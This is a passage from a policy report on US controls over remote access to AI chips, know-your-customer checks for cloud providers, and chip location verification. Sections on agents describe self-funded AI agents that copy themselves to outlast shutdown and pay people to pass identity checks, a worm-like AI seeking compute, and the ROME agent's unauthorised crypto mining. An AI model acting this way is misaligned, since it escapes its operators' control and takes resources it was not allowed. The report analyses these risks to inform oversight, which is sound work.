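One objection to the rule is its cost to the cloud industry. SemiAnalysis counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or cancelled since the rule, according to AIAIAI.FYI. The rule was meant to stop some of this business, so the figure does not show how much legitimate business it has stopped. Before BIS published the rule, Wang (2026) expected more compliance work for cloud companies and data centres in Southeast Asia, in *US weighs limits on China's access to chips in overseas data centers*. Every operator there has to find out who ultimately owns its large customers, including those with no connection to China.

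BIS replies that controls on shipping chips achieve little if the same companies can use the chips remotely. BIS (2026) presents the rule as bringing remote access into line with the existing controls on physical shipments. It argues that advanced models could help develop weapons or carry out cyberattacks, wherever a company trains them. Most small customers also fall below the threshold, as the arithmetic above shows, although a data centre may still have to ask who they are.

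A second dispute concerns earlier data centres that served Chinese customers. Morrison Foerster reports that the rule includes "significant but contestable assertions" about their legal status. This matters most to operators that relied on the 2009 opinion, because BIS could penalise them for past rentals that its own advice had appeared to allow.

The way the government made the rule has also drawn criticism. BIS attributes the text to the Treasury Department and the National Security Council, and a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan that this had never happened with a BIS rule. The government also put the rule into force without first asking for comments. Companies have until 19 January 2027 to comment, by which time most of the 90-day period will have passed.

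The United States also allows some sales of Nvidia's H200, a chip as fast as the H100 but with more memory, to China itself. This may make the controls look inconsistent, and the Institute for Security and Technology argues that the sales create ambiguity and make enforcement harder. However, under licensing terms in the Federal Register (2026), shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half the amount shipped to customers in the United States, and the buyer must screen its own customers to prevent unauthorised remote access. BIS was therefore already using chip licences to control remote access ten months before the November rule.

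Whether the rule will work depends largely on what Chinese companies do instead. SemiAnalysis suggests they may train models in China and run them abroad. It also estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have reached China. That would be roughly a million H100s, assuming each uses about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling. If smuggling on that scale is possible, making rental harder could increase demand for smuggled chips.

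That would leave the United States worse off, because a data centre can cut off a customer that rents chips, but nobody can easily recover chips that have reached China. This is a reason to grant some rental licences, with conditions, instead of refusing them all. BIS can do so because it decides case by case, but its decisions will take some time to show a pattern. China could also retaliate. EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026) reports that China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures the day after BIS issued the rule.

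### The Remote Access Security Act

Congress has tried to deal with remote access more directly. The House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act in 2024, but it stalled in the Senate. The House passed a revised version on 12 January 2026. According to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*, the bill would let BIS regulate foreigners' use of controlled items through the internet or the cloud.

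BIS would then no longer need to tie its rules to the movement of a chip. It could require a licence for remote access itself, including access to chips in the United States, which the November rule probably does not cover. Clear authority from Congress would also make it harder for companies to argue in court that BIS had stretched an export law to cover a service.

Opponents object to the bill's breadth. Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports resistance from industry groups and from foreign governments wary of giving the United States sweeping new authority over a service that crosses borders. American Action Forum's *AI Export Controls*, which covers an earlier version of the bill, warns that closing the loophole could hold back innovation. BIS could address some of these objections by keeping a high threshold, as it did in November, but the bill would let later administrations go further.

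The bill has supporters in both parties, including the Republican Tom Cotton and the Democrat Ron Wyden, who are among the sponsors of the Senate version, S. 3519 (Wise, 2026, *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*). In May 2026 the bill still needed the Senate's approval and the president's signature. If it has not become law when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors would have to introduce it again.

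## What can identity checks by cloud providers do when the customer is an agent?

Under the November 2026 rule on remote access, a data centre must find out where a large customer's ultimate parent company is headquartered. This is a know-your-customer (KYC) check, in which a business identifies its customers and their ultimate owners. Banks have run such checks for decades, and two American proposals would have compute providers run them too. Both are designed for a person or company that opens an account and decides how to use it. But an agent may use an account somebody else opened, buy through a middleman, or pay for each request without an account.

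### What banks have to do

American banks must identify their customers and, when a customer is a company, the people who ultimately own or control it (its beneficial owners). They must also assess each customer's risk, examine the risky ones more closely, monitor accounts and report suspicious activity to the Treasury. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposes a similar system for companies that rent out large amounts of compute.

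From 1972 to 1985 regulators did not enforce the reporting rules, and few banks followed them. After the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty, reporting rose sharply, but customers also became more evasive. Owners still hide behind shell companies, which exist mainly on paper. The system is also expensive. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that financial institutions worldwide spent $274.1 billion on financial-crime compliance in 2022, including $40.7 billion in the United States.

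### A scheme for the largest customers

Egan and Heim's scheme would cover providers with enough chips to train a frontier model, which are mostly large cloud companies. Only customers that used about as much compute as it takes to train such a model would face the full checks. The government could later extend the scheme to companies that train models on their own chips.

The threshold would be a total number of computing operations, set at first to roughly what it took to train GPT-4 or Claude 2. Egan and Heim put the cost of training GPT-4 at about $50 million. Providers already bill by the chip-hour, so they can estimate a customer's total:

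*operations = chips × hours × 3,600 × useful operations per second*

If 1,000 chips each performed 400 trillion useful operations a second for 30 days, they would perform about 10²⁴ operations in total, a hundredth of the threshold in California's SB 53. The government would review the threshold regularly, and might lower it as developers learned to train capable models with less compute, or raise it as society got better at managing the risks.

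A provider would get a warning when a customer reached 50% of the threshold and another at 80%. A customer that reached the threshold without passing the checks would lose access. Egan and Heim expect few surprises, because an order worth tens of millions of dollars usually involves negotiations with a sales team.

The provider would ask a company for proof of incorporation, its registered address and a list of its directors. It would also ask for each beneficial owner's date of birth, nationality, home address and identity number, and check the answers against government registries. The customer would have to explain in general terms what the compute was for, and the provider would look into anyone the customer sublet it to. Afterwards the provider would watch for use that didn't match the explanation, for example if a customer had said it would run a finished model but seemed to be training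 one.

Providers would keep most of this information to themselves and report only customers that matched a high-risk profile. A customer might match by being on a sanctions list, having strong ties to a country of concern, having unclear funding, or requesting far more compute than today's leading models need. The government could carry out spot checks, reward employees who reported violations, and order a provider to cut a customer off.

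The scheme covers compute used to develop models, but not compute used to run them, which is most of what agents use. In a footnote, however, Egan and Heim imagine an AI model that behaves like a computer worm and seeks more compute, perhaps to copy itself. They want providers to make sure that anyone who gets access is a legitimate legal entity.

### The rule proposed in January 2024

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) would apply a lighter check to many more customers. The proposed rule was aimed mainly at foreign hackers who rent American servers, attack from them and switch to new ones before investigators catch up. It sets no minimum size for identity checks, which would apply even to free trials.

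An American provider would collect every customer's name, address, email address, phone number and payment details, along with the internet addresses used to manage the account. It would then have to verify the identity of foreign customers and foreign beneficial owners, meaning people who exercise substantial control over a customer or own at least 25% of it. The provider would need a "reasonable belief" about who each person really is, but could decide how to reach it. BIS left out national identity numbers because it considered them too burdensome to verify.

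Each provider would need written procedures for customers it could not verify, including when to refuse or close an account. It would keep its records for two years after a customer closed or last used the account. It would certify its procedures to the Commerce Department every year and report how often verification had failed.

The rule treats American resellers as providers, with the same duties. A foreign reseller would need its own identification programme, and a provider with evidence that the reseller was not running one would have to end the relationship within 30 days. The definition of a provider excludes foreign subsidiaries of American providers, so an agent that rented a server from such a subsidiary might escape the check, unless the subsidiary counted as a reseller.

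Providers would also have to report foreign customers that trained large models capable of helping with cyberattacks. The Commerce Secretary could restrict accounts for a foreign person with a record of abuse, or for customers in a country where such abuse was common.

BIS had published an outline of the rule in 2021 and received 21 comments. Some commenters thought skilled attackers would get past identity checks. Most expected the rule to burden providers, and some warned that the power to restrict accounts would drive foreign customers to non-American companies. BIS responded by letting each provider fit its programme to its risks and by offering exemptions to those with strong security practices. It estimated that the rule would affect between 25 and 1,837 businesses. The upper figure includes every telecommunications reseller in the country, most of which probably sell no cloud services.

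AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, still listed the rule as a proposal in March 2025. By then, President Trump had revoked the 2023 executive order on which the reseller checks and training reports were based. The basic identity checks rest on a separate order that Trump signed in January 2021, so they kept their legal basis.

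### What a provider can see

A provider that has verified a customer's name still knows little about what the customer does with the provider's chips. Heim and colleagues describe four roles that providers could play in regulating AI, and examine how far providers could fill each one without reading a customer's code or data.

| Role | What the provider can use | What it can't see or control |
|---|---|---|
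| Securing models and data against theft | Locks, firewalls and access controls | How well the customer protects its own software and passwords |
| Keeping records | Payment details, internet addresses, types of chip and hours of use | What the chips computed |
| Verifying customers and their activities | Identity documents, power use, network traffic and chip activity | Which model or data the customer used |
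| Enforcing rules | The power to suspend an account or switch off machines | Whether a particular banned model is running |

Some of this evidence is easier to fake than the rest. A customer can give a false name or disguise its internet address, but it can hardly change the number of chip-hours on its bill. It can alter a job's pattern of power use and network traffic, though doing so will probably slow the job.

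A large training run is recognisable because thousands of chips work at a steady rate and exchange a lot of data with one another but little with the outside world. In one set of experiments, software trained on measurements of such patterns told ten kinds of AI model apart with 95% accuracy. The jobs in those tests were more standardised than those in a real data centre. Even a 5% error rate would mean about 500 mistakes in 10,000 jobs, which is too many if each could lead to a report to a regulator.

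None of these records show whether a person or an agent ordered a job. The agent's request carries the operator's credentials, and the cost appears on the operator's bill.

### An agent on its operator's account

If the Frankfurt lender's agent rents chips through the lender's cloud account, the provider identifies the lender. The lender is also the obvious party to hold responsible, although the agent's developer may share liability. This is the easiest case for identity checks and the most common one today.

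The provider still learns little about the agent from the check. The provider verifies the lender once, and the agent can then start hundreds of jobs that nobody reviews. An identity check would not have exposed the ROME agent's cryptocurrency mining, because the agent was running on its developers' own training servers. Egan and Heim's idea of comparing actual use with the stated purpose might catch something similar, but they intended it for customers large enough to train frontier models.

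An agent could also open a second account and fill in the lender's details correctly. The provider would then have identified the right company, but the lender might not know the account existed. To prevent this, the provider would have to confirm that someone with authority at the lender had approved the account. If a thief used stolen credentials, the provider would misidentify the customer, because the thief's agent would look like the lender's.

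### Buying through a router or reseller

A request sent through a router may pass through several businesses. The router's owner knows the lender, the company hosting the model knows the router's owner, and the data centre's operator may know only the hosting company. Each can identify its own customer correctly without the data centre's operator learning who is behind the request.

The 2024 proposal would extend checks along this chain for rented servers. It covers services that let customers run software they choose, so a router that only passes requests to ready-made models would probably fall outside it. Heim and colleagues also exclude services that sell access to ready-made models from their definition of a compute provider. An agent that did all its work by calling such models could therefore avoid both schemes without intending to.

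The lender remains responsible for its agent, and a reseller would be responsible for its own failure to check. The checks are weakest at the least careful reseller. If it keeps poor records, investigators who start at the data centre may never identify the lender. BIS gave this problem as a reason for including foreign resellers. In the 30 days allowed for dropping a bad reseller, an agent that rents machines by the hour could also finish hundreds of jobs and move to another reseller.

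### Paying by machine

*SoK* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) surveys several new systems that let software pay for services directly. With x402, which the cryptocurrency company Coinbase started, an agent asks a server for something that costs money. The server replies with the web's standard code for "payment required" and instructions that software can read. The agent pays and repeats the request, and the server delivers. The two sides don't need an existing billing relationship.

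AP2 works with both traditional payment systems and blockchains. The agents first agree on a machine-readable description of the payment, then carry it out. A third system, MPP, comes from the payments company Stripe and the blockchain Tempo. It handles single payments and also lets an agent set money aside at the start of a session, then spend it bit by bit with signed vouchers.

In early 2026, Mao and colleagues judged MPP the most mature of these systems. x402 had early users but was not yet a standard, and AP2 had no widely adopted implementation. The sums were small. Agents had reportedly paid one another just over $3 million on one platform, Virtuals, and nobody had audited that figure.

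Whether anyone can identify the buyer depends on where the money comes from. A card or bank account leads back to a person or company that a bank has checked. A cryptocurrency wallet belongs to whoever holds its keys, so the cloud provider may learn only the wallet's address. Whoever deployed the agent may still be liable, but an injured party would have to find them first.

Providers usually perform KYC checks when a customer opens an account, but a sale through x402 may not involve an account. The 2024 proposal applies to accounts, and it is unclear whether a single paid request would count as one. A seller could ask for identification before accepting payment, but that would remove much of the convenience that makes these systems attractive.

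Agents can already buy some compute with cryptocurrency. Qu and colleagues list OpenRouter among the services that accept it for model requests, and report that some newer cloud services accept it for rented machines. Paying this way can keep a buyer anonymous only if the service does not also check identities.

### An agent that pays its own way

The hardest case for identity checks is an agent that earns its own money and has no operator. Qu and colleagues call this a self-sovereign agent and describe four levels leading to it. At level 1, a person supplies the agent's accounts and compute, and can stop it by withdrawing them. At level 2, the agent earns enough to cover its costs but still depends on one host, which can shut it down. At level 3, it can rent new machines and copy itself onto them. At level 4, it can also rewrite its own tools and strategies when a platform changes its rules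 or it loses a source of income.

The agent reaches level 2 when its expected revenue over some period, *E[R]*, at least covers its costs:

*E[R] ≥ C(inference) + C(tools) + C(cloud) + C(transactions) + C(retries)*

The last term covers failed attempts that the agent still has to pay for. In one of Qu and colleagues' examples, an agent reportedly earned about $200 in a week by writing and publishing more than 2,000 blog posts, or roughly 10 cents a post. In another, the developer of a different model gives a running cost of about $1 an hour. An agent with that income and running cost would spend $168 on a week of continuous work and have $32 left for everything else. The figures come from different systems, so they only show that the margin could be thin.

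At Level 3, the agent survives if it starts new copies faster than others shut them down. If providers shut down three copies a day and the agent can start only two, it eventually disappears. Identity checks help by making each new copy slower and harder to start, even if they don't stop every one.

Qu and colleagues present such agents as a near-term possibility but also give evidence that current ones fall short. The Remote Labor Index tests agents on real freelance projects such as animation, game development and architectural design. A leading agent completed only 2.5% of them to an acceptable standard. Agents have improved a great deal since that 2025 score, so it is a poor guide to what they could earn today.

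Other obstacles may last longer. Small mistakes build up over long projects, and an agent that changes its own code can break something that used to work. Researchers also lack a test that measures an agent's income and costs together. Most agents that hold their own money depend on a single source of income, usually the sale of novelty cryptocurrencies.

A provider that dealt only with verified people and companies would turn away a self-funded agent that tried to rent a server, which is the outcome Egan and Heim wanted. Qu and colleagues reply that such controls would make these agents rarer but not eliminate them, because an agent can spread across providers and countries. An agent might also pay someone to open an account in their own name. Agents can already hire people online for physical tasks, and a person hired to open an account would pass an identity check without having any control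 over the agent.

Courts would look for a developer or deployer to hold liable, but that person might be anonymous or have lost control of the agent long ago. Qu and colleagues discuss giving such agents a limited legal status, so that a court could fine them, freeze their funds or make them carry insurance. They warn that people could use this status to avoid liability themselves, and would still hold liable those who help deploy an agent or profit from it.

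Self-funded agents could also end up under weaker rules without preferring them. Strict providers would refuse copies of an agent, while those accepted by lax providers would keep running and pay for more copies. Over time, most of the surviving copies would be in countries with weak checks. No one has observed this, but it follows from the race between copying and shutdown if checks differ between countries.

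### Why thresholds for training miss agents

Egan and Heim expect nearly every customer to be either far below their threshold or well above it. This is reasonable for companies that train models, because a frontier training run uses far more computation than ordinary work. Heim and colleagues estimate that a customer would need about 60,000 H100 chips for 90 days to reach 10²⁶ operations. At the faster rate per chip assumed earlier, about 32,000 would be enough.

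An agent's jobs are tiny by comparison. At the same rate, SkyPilot's eight-hour trial on 16 chips would use about 1.8 × 10²⁰ operations. It would take more than 500,000 such trials to reach 10²⁶, so a provider that waited for the warning at 50% would never notice the agent.

A lower threshold would catch more agents but would not separate dangerous jobs from harmless ones. A large training run is a fair sign that somebody is building a powerful model, but an agent can send fraudulent emails or break into a computer with a model that somebody else trained. Egan and Heim acknowledge that some specialised models are dangerous without needing much compute, and would leave them to other safeguards.

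Many small jobs can also add up, but if an agent splits them among providers, as in the earlier example of structuring, no provider sees the total. Heim and colleagues suggest that providers also track how fast a customer is computing. A customer that splits a model's training between two providers might stay below the limit on total computing at each, but its speed would reveal the size of the project. This works for large training runs but not for an agent's small jobs, which are not unusually fast.

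Other signals would suit agents better. Qu and colleagues propose watching for unusual patterns in how software acquires compute. For example, one account might open machines in five countries within a minute, or replace each machine as soon as a provider shut it down. Legitimate schedulers also do some of these things, such as moving jobs between regions to save money, so a provider would need to ask questions before cutting anyone off.

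### Cost and privacy

The main argument that Egan and Heim's scheme would not cost too much is that few providers and customers would have to take part. Those customers would be spending tens of millions of dollars, and they already have most of the documents because their banks ask for them. The argument is weaker if governments extend full checks to ordinary agents. A $10 check would be trivial for a $50 million training run but would cost twice as much as a $5 job.

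Extending identity checks to small jobs would also put more people's privacy at risk. Heim and colleagues point out that frontier developers are companies, and that laws such as the GDPR protect people more than companies. But even checks on companies would collect the home addresses and identity numbers of their beneficial owners, who are people. Checks for small jobs would collect such details from students, freelancers and hobbyists too, and more providers would hold files worth stealing.

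Supporters reply that providers can do most of this checking without looking at customers' code or data. The 2024 proposal would also let only employees who needed identity records see them. To find customers who split their work across providers, Egan and Heim suggest a cryptographic method that lets two providers learn which customers they share without revealing the rest of their lists. American competition law may restrict such sharing between rivals, so Egan and Heim ask the government to publish guidance on what the law allows.

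Skilled criminals will get past some checks, as they do in banking, but the records can still help investigators afterwards. The risk of losing a false identity that took effort to create is also a deterrent. That deterrent is weaker if software can easily produce convincing false identities, a possibility neither proposal considers.

As a compromise, Egan and Heim suggest a light check for every customer and a full check for only the largest. This would fit agents better than either proposal alone. The 2024 rule would supply the light check for foreign customers who rent servers, but a government would still have to decide what to do about domestic customers and hosted models.

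### Identifiers that lead back to a person

A provider could also check who is responsible for an agent each time the agent makes a request. *How to Count AIs*, a law article, calls this "thin" identification, which means tying everything an AI does to a human who can answer for it. "Thick" identification means telling agents apart and tracking each one over time. This is difficult because agents can copy themselves, split and merge, and what looks like one agent may be several models working together.

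For compute, thin identification could work like a company card. A trusted body would check the Frankfurt lender's identity once and issue a credential, which the agent would attach to every request. A router would pass the credential to the data centre, which could then trace the job to the lender without holding copies of the directors' passports. The lender could set a spending limit and cancel the credential if somebody stole it. Mao and colleagues describe a draft standard for the Ethereum blockchain, ERC-8004, that combines identity checks for agents with spending limits and a way to revoke their authority.

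Such a credential would help most when an agent buys through a router or pays by machine, because today's checks fail to identify the operator in those cases. It would not show that the lender had approved a particular job. Its only use against an agent with no operator would be to give providers a clear reason to refuse it.

*How to Count AIs* proposes a new kind of company for agents, the "A-corp", which people would own and AIs would run. It could hold property, sign contracts and go to court. An A-corp that rented chips would have a human owner on record, which would provide thin identification. The article argues that thick identification would follow from the AIs' interests. An AI that controlled an A-corp's money would share control only with AIs with the same goals, so each A-corp would come to act as a single, stable agent that fines and lawsuits could influence.

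This depends on agents caring about the resources they control, and an agent trained only to finish its current task may not. An A-corp could also become another kind of shell company, with a stand-in as its registered owner. The banks' rules on beneficial ownership exist because people do this with ordinary companies.

An identifier works only if providers turn away agents that lack one. If providers in some countries don't, unidentified agents will collect there, as they would under uneven KYC rules. But a credential accepted everywhere would make an ordinary operator's agent less likely to learn to avoid careful providers, because their checks would no longer stop it from running jobs. Requiring new documents at every provider would have the opposite effect.

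## Can anyone prove where a computation ran?

Proving where an agent's job ran means showing that a particular chip is in a particular country, that the job ran on that chip, and that the agent ordered the job. Each claim needs its own evidence. The Frankfurt lender's provider may well have chips in Frankfurt but process the loan applications in Virginia. Proof that it processed them in Frankfurt wouldn't show whether the agent or an employee had sent them.

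A legal claim can fail for lack of evidence about where a computation ran. Getty dropped its claim about training because it had no evidence that Stability had trained the model in the UK.

The table sets out what each kind of evidence can support at best.

| Evidence | Is the chip in this country? | Did the job run on this chip? | Did the agent order the job? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider's logs and invoices | On the provider's word | On the provider's word | Shows only which account or credential sent it |
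| Attestation | No | Yes, if it covers the software that ran the job | No |
| Timing of a signed reply | Yes, within a certain radius | No | No |
| Inspection | Yes, on the day of the visit | No | No |

### Provider records and signed statements

Most customers have only the provider's records. AWS's log shows the region where each request ran, but AWS writes the log, and customers can't check it independently. A Bedrock invoice doesn't show that region.

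A large cloud company would risk a lot by falsifying its logs, since auditors or employees could expose it. A small reseller that moves customers onto cheaper machines abroad has less to lose. According to *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, researchers had this kind of provider in mind when they developed most of the methods for locating a remote computer by timing its replies.

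Attestation reduces the need to trust the provider. An attestation is a statement about a chip's identity or the software it runs, signed by the chip with a secret key that the manufacturer put in it. Anyone with the matching public key can check which chip signed the statement and whether anyone has altered it since.

Suppose the lender rents a machine whose chip supports attestation. The lender checks the chip's signature to confirm that the machine is running the lender's program. The lender then encrypts the loan applications so that only that program can read them. If the program returns the right answers, the lender has good evidence that the job ran on that chip.

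But the signature doesn't show where the chip is. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026) adds that many rented chips, especially consumer models on open marketplaces, offer customers no attestation at all. If the lender calls a hosted model instead of renting a machine, the provider chooses both the chip and the software, so the lender can't set up this check itself.

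### Timing a signed reply

Delay-based location verification combines a chip's signature with the fact that no signal can travel faster than light. It works in four steps:

1. A landmark server, which is a trusted server at a known location, sends the chip a new random number as a challenge.
2. The chip signs the number and sends it back. Nobody can reuse an old reply, because the number is different each time.
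3. The server checks the signature and measures the round-trip time.
4. The server converts that time into the greatest distance at which the chip could be.

Light in optical fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond, and the signal has to travel both ways, so

*maximum distance = 200 km per ms × round-trip time ÷ 2*

A reply after 4 ms puts the chip within 400 km of the server. If several servers run the test, the chip must be in the area where their circles overlap. The round trip also includes the time the chip spends signing the number, which makes each circle a little larger than necessary.

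IAPS expects timing to locate a chip to within 10 to 1,000 km, depending on the method and on how many servers are nearby. GPS is far more precise, but its signals don't get through the walls of data centres and are easy to fake, as Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains. Timing also doesn't reveal the chip's exact position or the data it is processing, which matters to companies that share their buildings with competitors.

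### An example near a border

IAPS imagines a Russian company that installs a chip in the Russian city of Kaliningrad and reports it as being in Gdansk, Poland, about 100 km away. Suppose there is a landmark server in Gdansk. If the chip replies to the server in less than 1 ms, it can't be in Kaliningrad. A reply after 0.6 ms, for example, means the chip is within 60 km of the server. If the reply takes longer, say 4 ms, the chip could be in either city.

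A chip that really is in Gdansk can miss this cut-off because internet traffic often takes detours. IAPS traced a message from Moscow to New York that travelled 11,050 km through Stockholm and Munich, instead of the direct 7,500 km. Timing a chip over that route would show only that it was within 11,050 km of the server, even if nothing else slowed the message down. Verifiers therefore need servers close to the big data centres, and more of them near borders.

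Signals can also travel faster than 200 km per millisecond. Radio signals through air or space travel at nearly 300 km per millisecond, the speed of light in a vacuum, and a cautious verifier could use that speed instead. A reply after 0.6 ms would then put the chip within 90 km, which still rules out Kaliningrad, but a reply after 0.8 ms would put it within 120 km, which does not. No signal can exceed the higher speed, but many chips whose owners reported their location truthfully would fail the test. From trials with real network times, IAPS estimates that this could happen in more than half of cases.

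### Why delay can hide a chip but not bring it nearer

Timing can prove that a chip is near a server but not that it is far away, which is why Alpay and Alpay call it "one-sided evidence". A data centre can always delay a chip's reply, which enlarges the circle the chip could be in. It can't make the reply arrive before the signal has had time to travel there and back, so a chip in Kaliningrad can't pass for one next door to the server in Gdansk.

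This suits the lender better than it suits a regulator. The lender wants to show that a chip is in Frankfurt, and a fast reply to a server there would do that. A regulator who suspects that a chip has gone to a forbidden country can't prove it from slow replies, but can treat them as a reason to investigate. IAPS's list of warning signs includes chips that stop replying or that nobody can locate.

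The guarantee also holds only if the reply comes from the right chip, the landmark servers are honest, and the signal travels no faster than assumed. IAPS expects timing to deter most smugglers but warns that adversaries with moderate or advanced technical skills could manipulate the results.

Even a perfect location check wouldn't enforce the November 2026 rule on remote access. If a Chinese company rents 1,000 H100s in Malaysia without the required licence, the chips would pass the check because they are where their owner says they are. Location verification can help detect smuggled chips, but the authorities need to know who is using the chips to detect an unlawful rental.

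### Recognising a chip without its key

A thief with physical access to a chip might extract its secret key, then move the chip abroad and leave behind another machine that uses the key to answer in its place. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel, 2026) proposes recognising a chip by small manufacturing differences, which are harder to copy than a key.

Their program makes the parts of a chip race to update a shared counter. The order in which they succeed varies from chip to chip, so it serves as a fingerprint. The server also sends a number that changes the conditions of the race, so a fingerprint recorded for one number can't be used for another. Before selling a chip, the manufacturer would record its fingerprints for many of these numbers. To check the chip later, the server would send one of the numbers and compare the resulting fingerprint with the record.

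Tee and Happel tested this on 24 rented Nvidia H200 chips. They ran the program ten times on each chip with each of two numbers, for 480 runs in all. They used eight of each ten runs to build the record and the other two to test it. A single run identified the right chip 98.8% of the time. When they ran the test twice and kept the better match, accuracy rose to 100%.

All the chips were the same model, which makes this a demanding test, but there were only 24 of them, and a large data centre has thousands. Tee and Happel have not yet established whether a fingerprint stays the same as a chip ages, heats up or moves to another building. They also can't rule out that someone could simulate a chip well enough to produce its fingerprint elsewhere.

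Timing is a bigger obstacle. Each run takes about 2.9 seconds, which the server has to subtract from the total response time to work out the distance. If the running time varied by 1%, or 29 ms, the distance would be uncertain by 2,900 km. The program can help identify which chip replied, but to show where the chip is, it would need to be much faster or take almost exactly the same time on every run.

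### A check that customers can run themselves

Both of these methods need help from the manufacturer. Alpay and Alpay's alternative, the topology certificate, only requires a customer to run an ordinary program on a rented chip. The program measures how long each of the chip's processing units takes to read from different areas of memory. The certificate summarises these measurements, along with timings from the network, and includes codes that reveal any later change to the data. Someone without access to the chip can check the certificate.

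Alpay and Alpay tried this on five rented chips. One of them, an RTX 5090, ran at full load for six hours, and its pattern of memory delays hardly changed. Using these patterns, software could match all 358 processing units on the RTX 5090 and an RTX PRO 6000 to the correct chip. Because those are different products, the experiment doesn't show that the method can tell apart two chips of the same model. For that, Alpay and Alpay rely on earlier research.

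The measurements also showed what kind of chip the customer had received. Nvidia's B200 has two joined halves, and reading from the far half took 308 clock cycles, compared with 278 for the near half. The much older V100 showed no such division. A provider that charged for a B200 but supplied a V100 would have trouble hiding it.

The location results depended on how many measuring points were nearby. In one run, 30 public servers timed a machine supposedly in Sofia, and the smallest circle had a radius of 3,168 km. The test correctly rejected nine of 11 false locations, but timing alone couldn't rule out Reykjavik. For the B200, Alpay and Alpay used 169 probes from RIPE Atlas, a worldwide network of small measuring devices. They discarded one probe with an impossible result, and the rest placed the machine within 44 km of the data centre the provider had named. The nearest probe got its reply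 in 0.79 ms, so by the formula above it was at most 79 km from the machine. The V100 had fewer probes nearby, and the result was accurate only to within 270 km.

An accuracy of 44 km is easily enough to tell Frankfurt from Virginia. At 270 km, the lender couldn't tell whether its machine was in Germany or France. That distinction makes no difference under the GDPR's rules on transfers but could matter for copyright.

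The certificate's weak point is the link between the location and the chip. In the B200 test, the probes timed replies from a network port on the rented machine, not from the chip. The certificate stores both sets of measurements together, but the location applies to the chip only if the port and the chip are in the same place. A provider can also refuse to let the customer run the program.

An agent that rents machines could run such a test before starting a job. It couldn't test a hosted model this way, because it can't run its own program on the provider's chips. Timing the model's answers wouldn't work either, because by the formula, an answer that takes two seconds shows only that the chip is within 200,000 km, five times the Earth's circumference.

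### Inspections and how the methods compare

An inspector can visit a data centre and compare the serial numbers on a sample of chips with the export records. This needs no new technology, but it is slow and expensive, and a determined company can fake what the inspector sees. American prosecutors allege that three men linked to the server maker Super Micro used non-working replicas to stand in for servers already smuggled to China. Inspectors therefore need to check that the equipment runs, and a digitally signed message from a running chip is better evidence than a serial number on a label.

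*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) compares ten methods that governments could introduce within about a year. It rates a method as highly effective if state-linked groups, companies with hidden owners and professional smugglers would all find it hard to evade.

| Method | What it checks | Effectiveness | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-site inspection | Where chips are | High | Invasive |
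| Return of randomly chosen chips at short notice | Where chips are | High | Relatively invasive |
| Delay-based verification | Where chips are | High | Not invasive |
| Fixed cameras | Where chips are | Medium | Relatively invasive, during setup |
| Video tour directed by an auditor | Where chips are | Medium | Relatively invasive |
| Export documents | Where chips are | Low | Not invasive |
| Stricter KYC checks | Who the customer is | Medium | Not invasive |
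| Audits of KYC checks | Whether exporters did those checks | Medium | Not invasive |
| Comparison of declared use with the customer's business | What the chips are for | Low | Not invasive |
| Compute provisioning audit | How much compute each customer gets | Medium | Relatively invasive |

For a return request, BIS would pick a chip's serial number at random and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to send that chip to a nearby American embassy, consulate or trade office. An owner who had smuggled the chip to another country would struggle to get it back in time. Honest owners would have little extra work, since data centres already replace faulty chips.

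These ratings are Avellar and Grunewald's judgement and do not come from tests. *Tracking AI Chips* (2026), from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, is more sceptical. It finds that only physical inspections and timing are good enough, and that even timing has "significant shortcomings". A co-author of the report told Tavenner, in an interview for *Should We Track AI Chips?*, that neither inspecting chips by video nor having them sent in by post is secure enough. Avellar and Grunewald disagree about the postal method, which they rate as highly as a visit by an inspector.

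The two groups' views on timing are closer than the word "high" suggests. Avellar and Grunewald accept that capable adversaries could evade timing checks, and that these checks can't follow a chip while it is switched off for shipping or storage. Both groups would use timing for routine checks and send inspectors when something looked wrong.

Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* describes a different approach, in which neighbouring machines regularly check that they are still together. The checks don't reveal where the group is, but a smuggler would have to move all the machines at once to avoid disrupting them.

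All ten methods in the table check chips or customers. None can establish that a particular job ran on a particular chip.

### Auditing what customers receive

A compute provisioning audit comes closest to recording jobs. It measures how much computing a provider has supplied to each customer over a period. Avellar and Grunewald would have the provider collect its records of which chips each customer used, along with bills and any measurements of activity or power use. The provider would then estimate each customer's total operations from chip-hours, much as in Egan and Heim's scheme, multiplying them by the chip's peak speed and the share of that peak actually used. It would compare the total with the customer's billed chip-hours and report to BIS or an accredited auditor twice a year.

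The share of the peak that a customer uses is the least reliable number in this calculation. A provider that can't measure this share has to estimate it from power use or assume a standard value. If the provider assumed 40% for a customer who achieved only 20%, it would report twice the true amount.

Splitting work between providers is a problem here too. In the earlier example, a company rents 700 H100s from each of three unrelated providers, and each chip performs 400 trillion useful operations a second. Each provider's half-yearly report would show about 4.4 × 10²⁴ operations. The total, about 1.3 × 10²⁵, is above the AI Act's threshold for systemic risk, but nobody would know unless somebody combined the three reports. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that providers share information about customers, as banks do to detect fraud.

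Avellar and Grunewald wrote before the November rule, when the United States did not directly limit how much computing power a foreign data centre could rent to a Chinese company. Such audits would now have an immediate use. But the rule limits the power of the chips a customer can use at once, so an auditor would have to measure the largest number of chips used on any day instead of the total number of operations.

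Because these audits reveal a lot about customers' business, Avellar and Grunewald suggest limiting them to large customers in high-risk countries. An ordinary agent would be too small to be audited, and an audit report would list only the operator's total, not the jobs the agent had ordered.

### Cost and Nvidia's software

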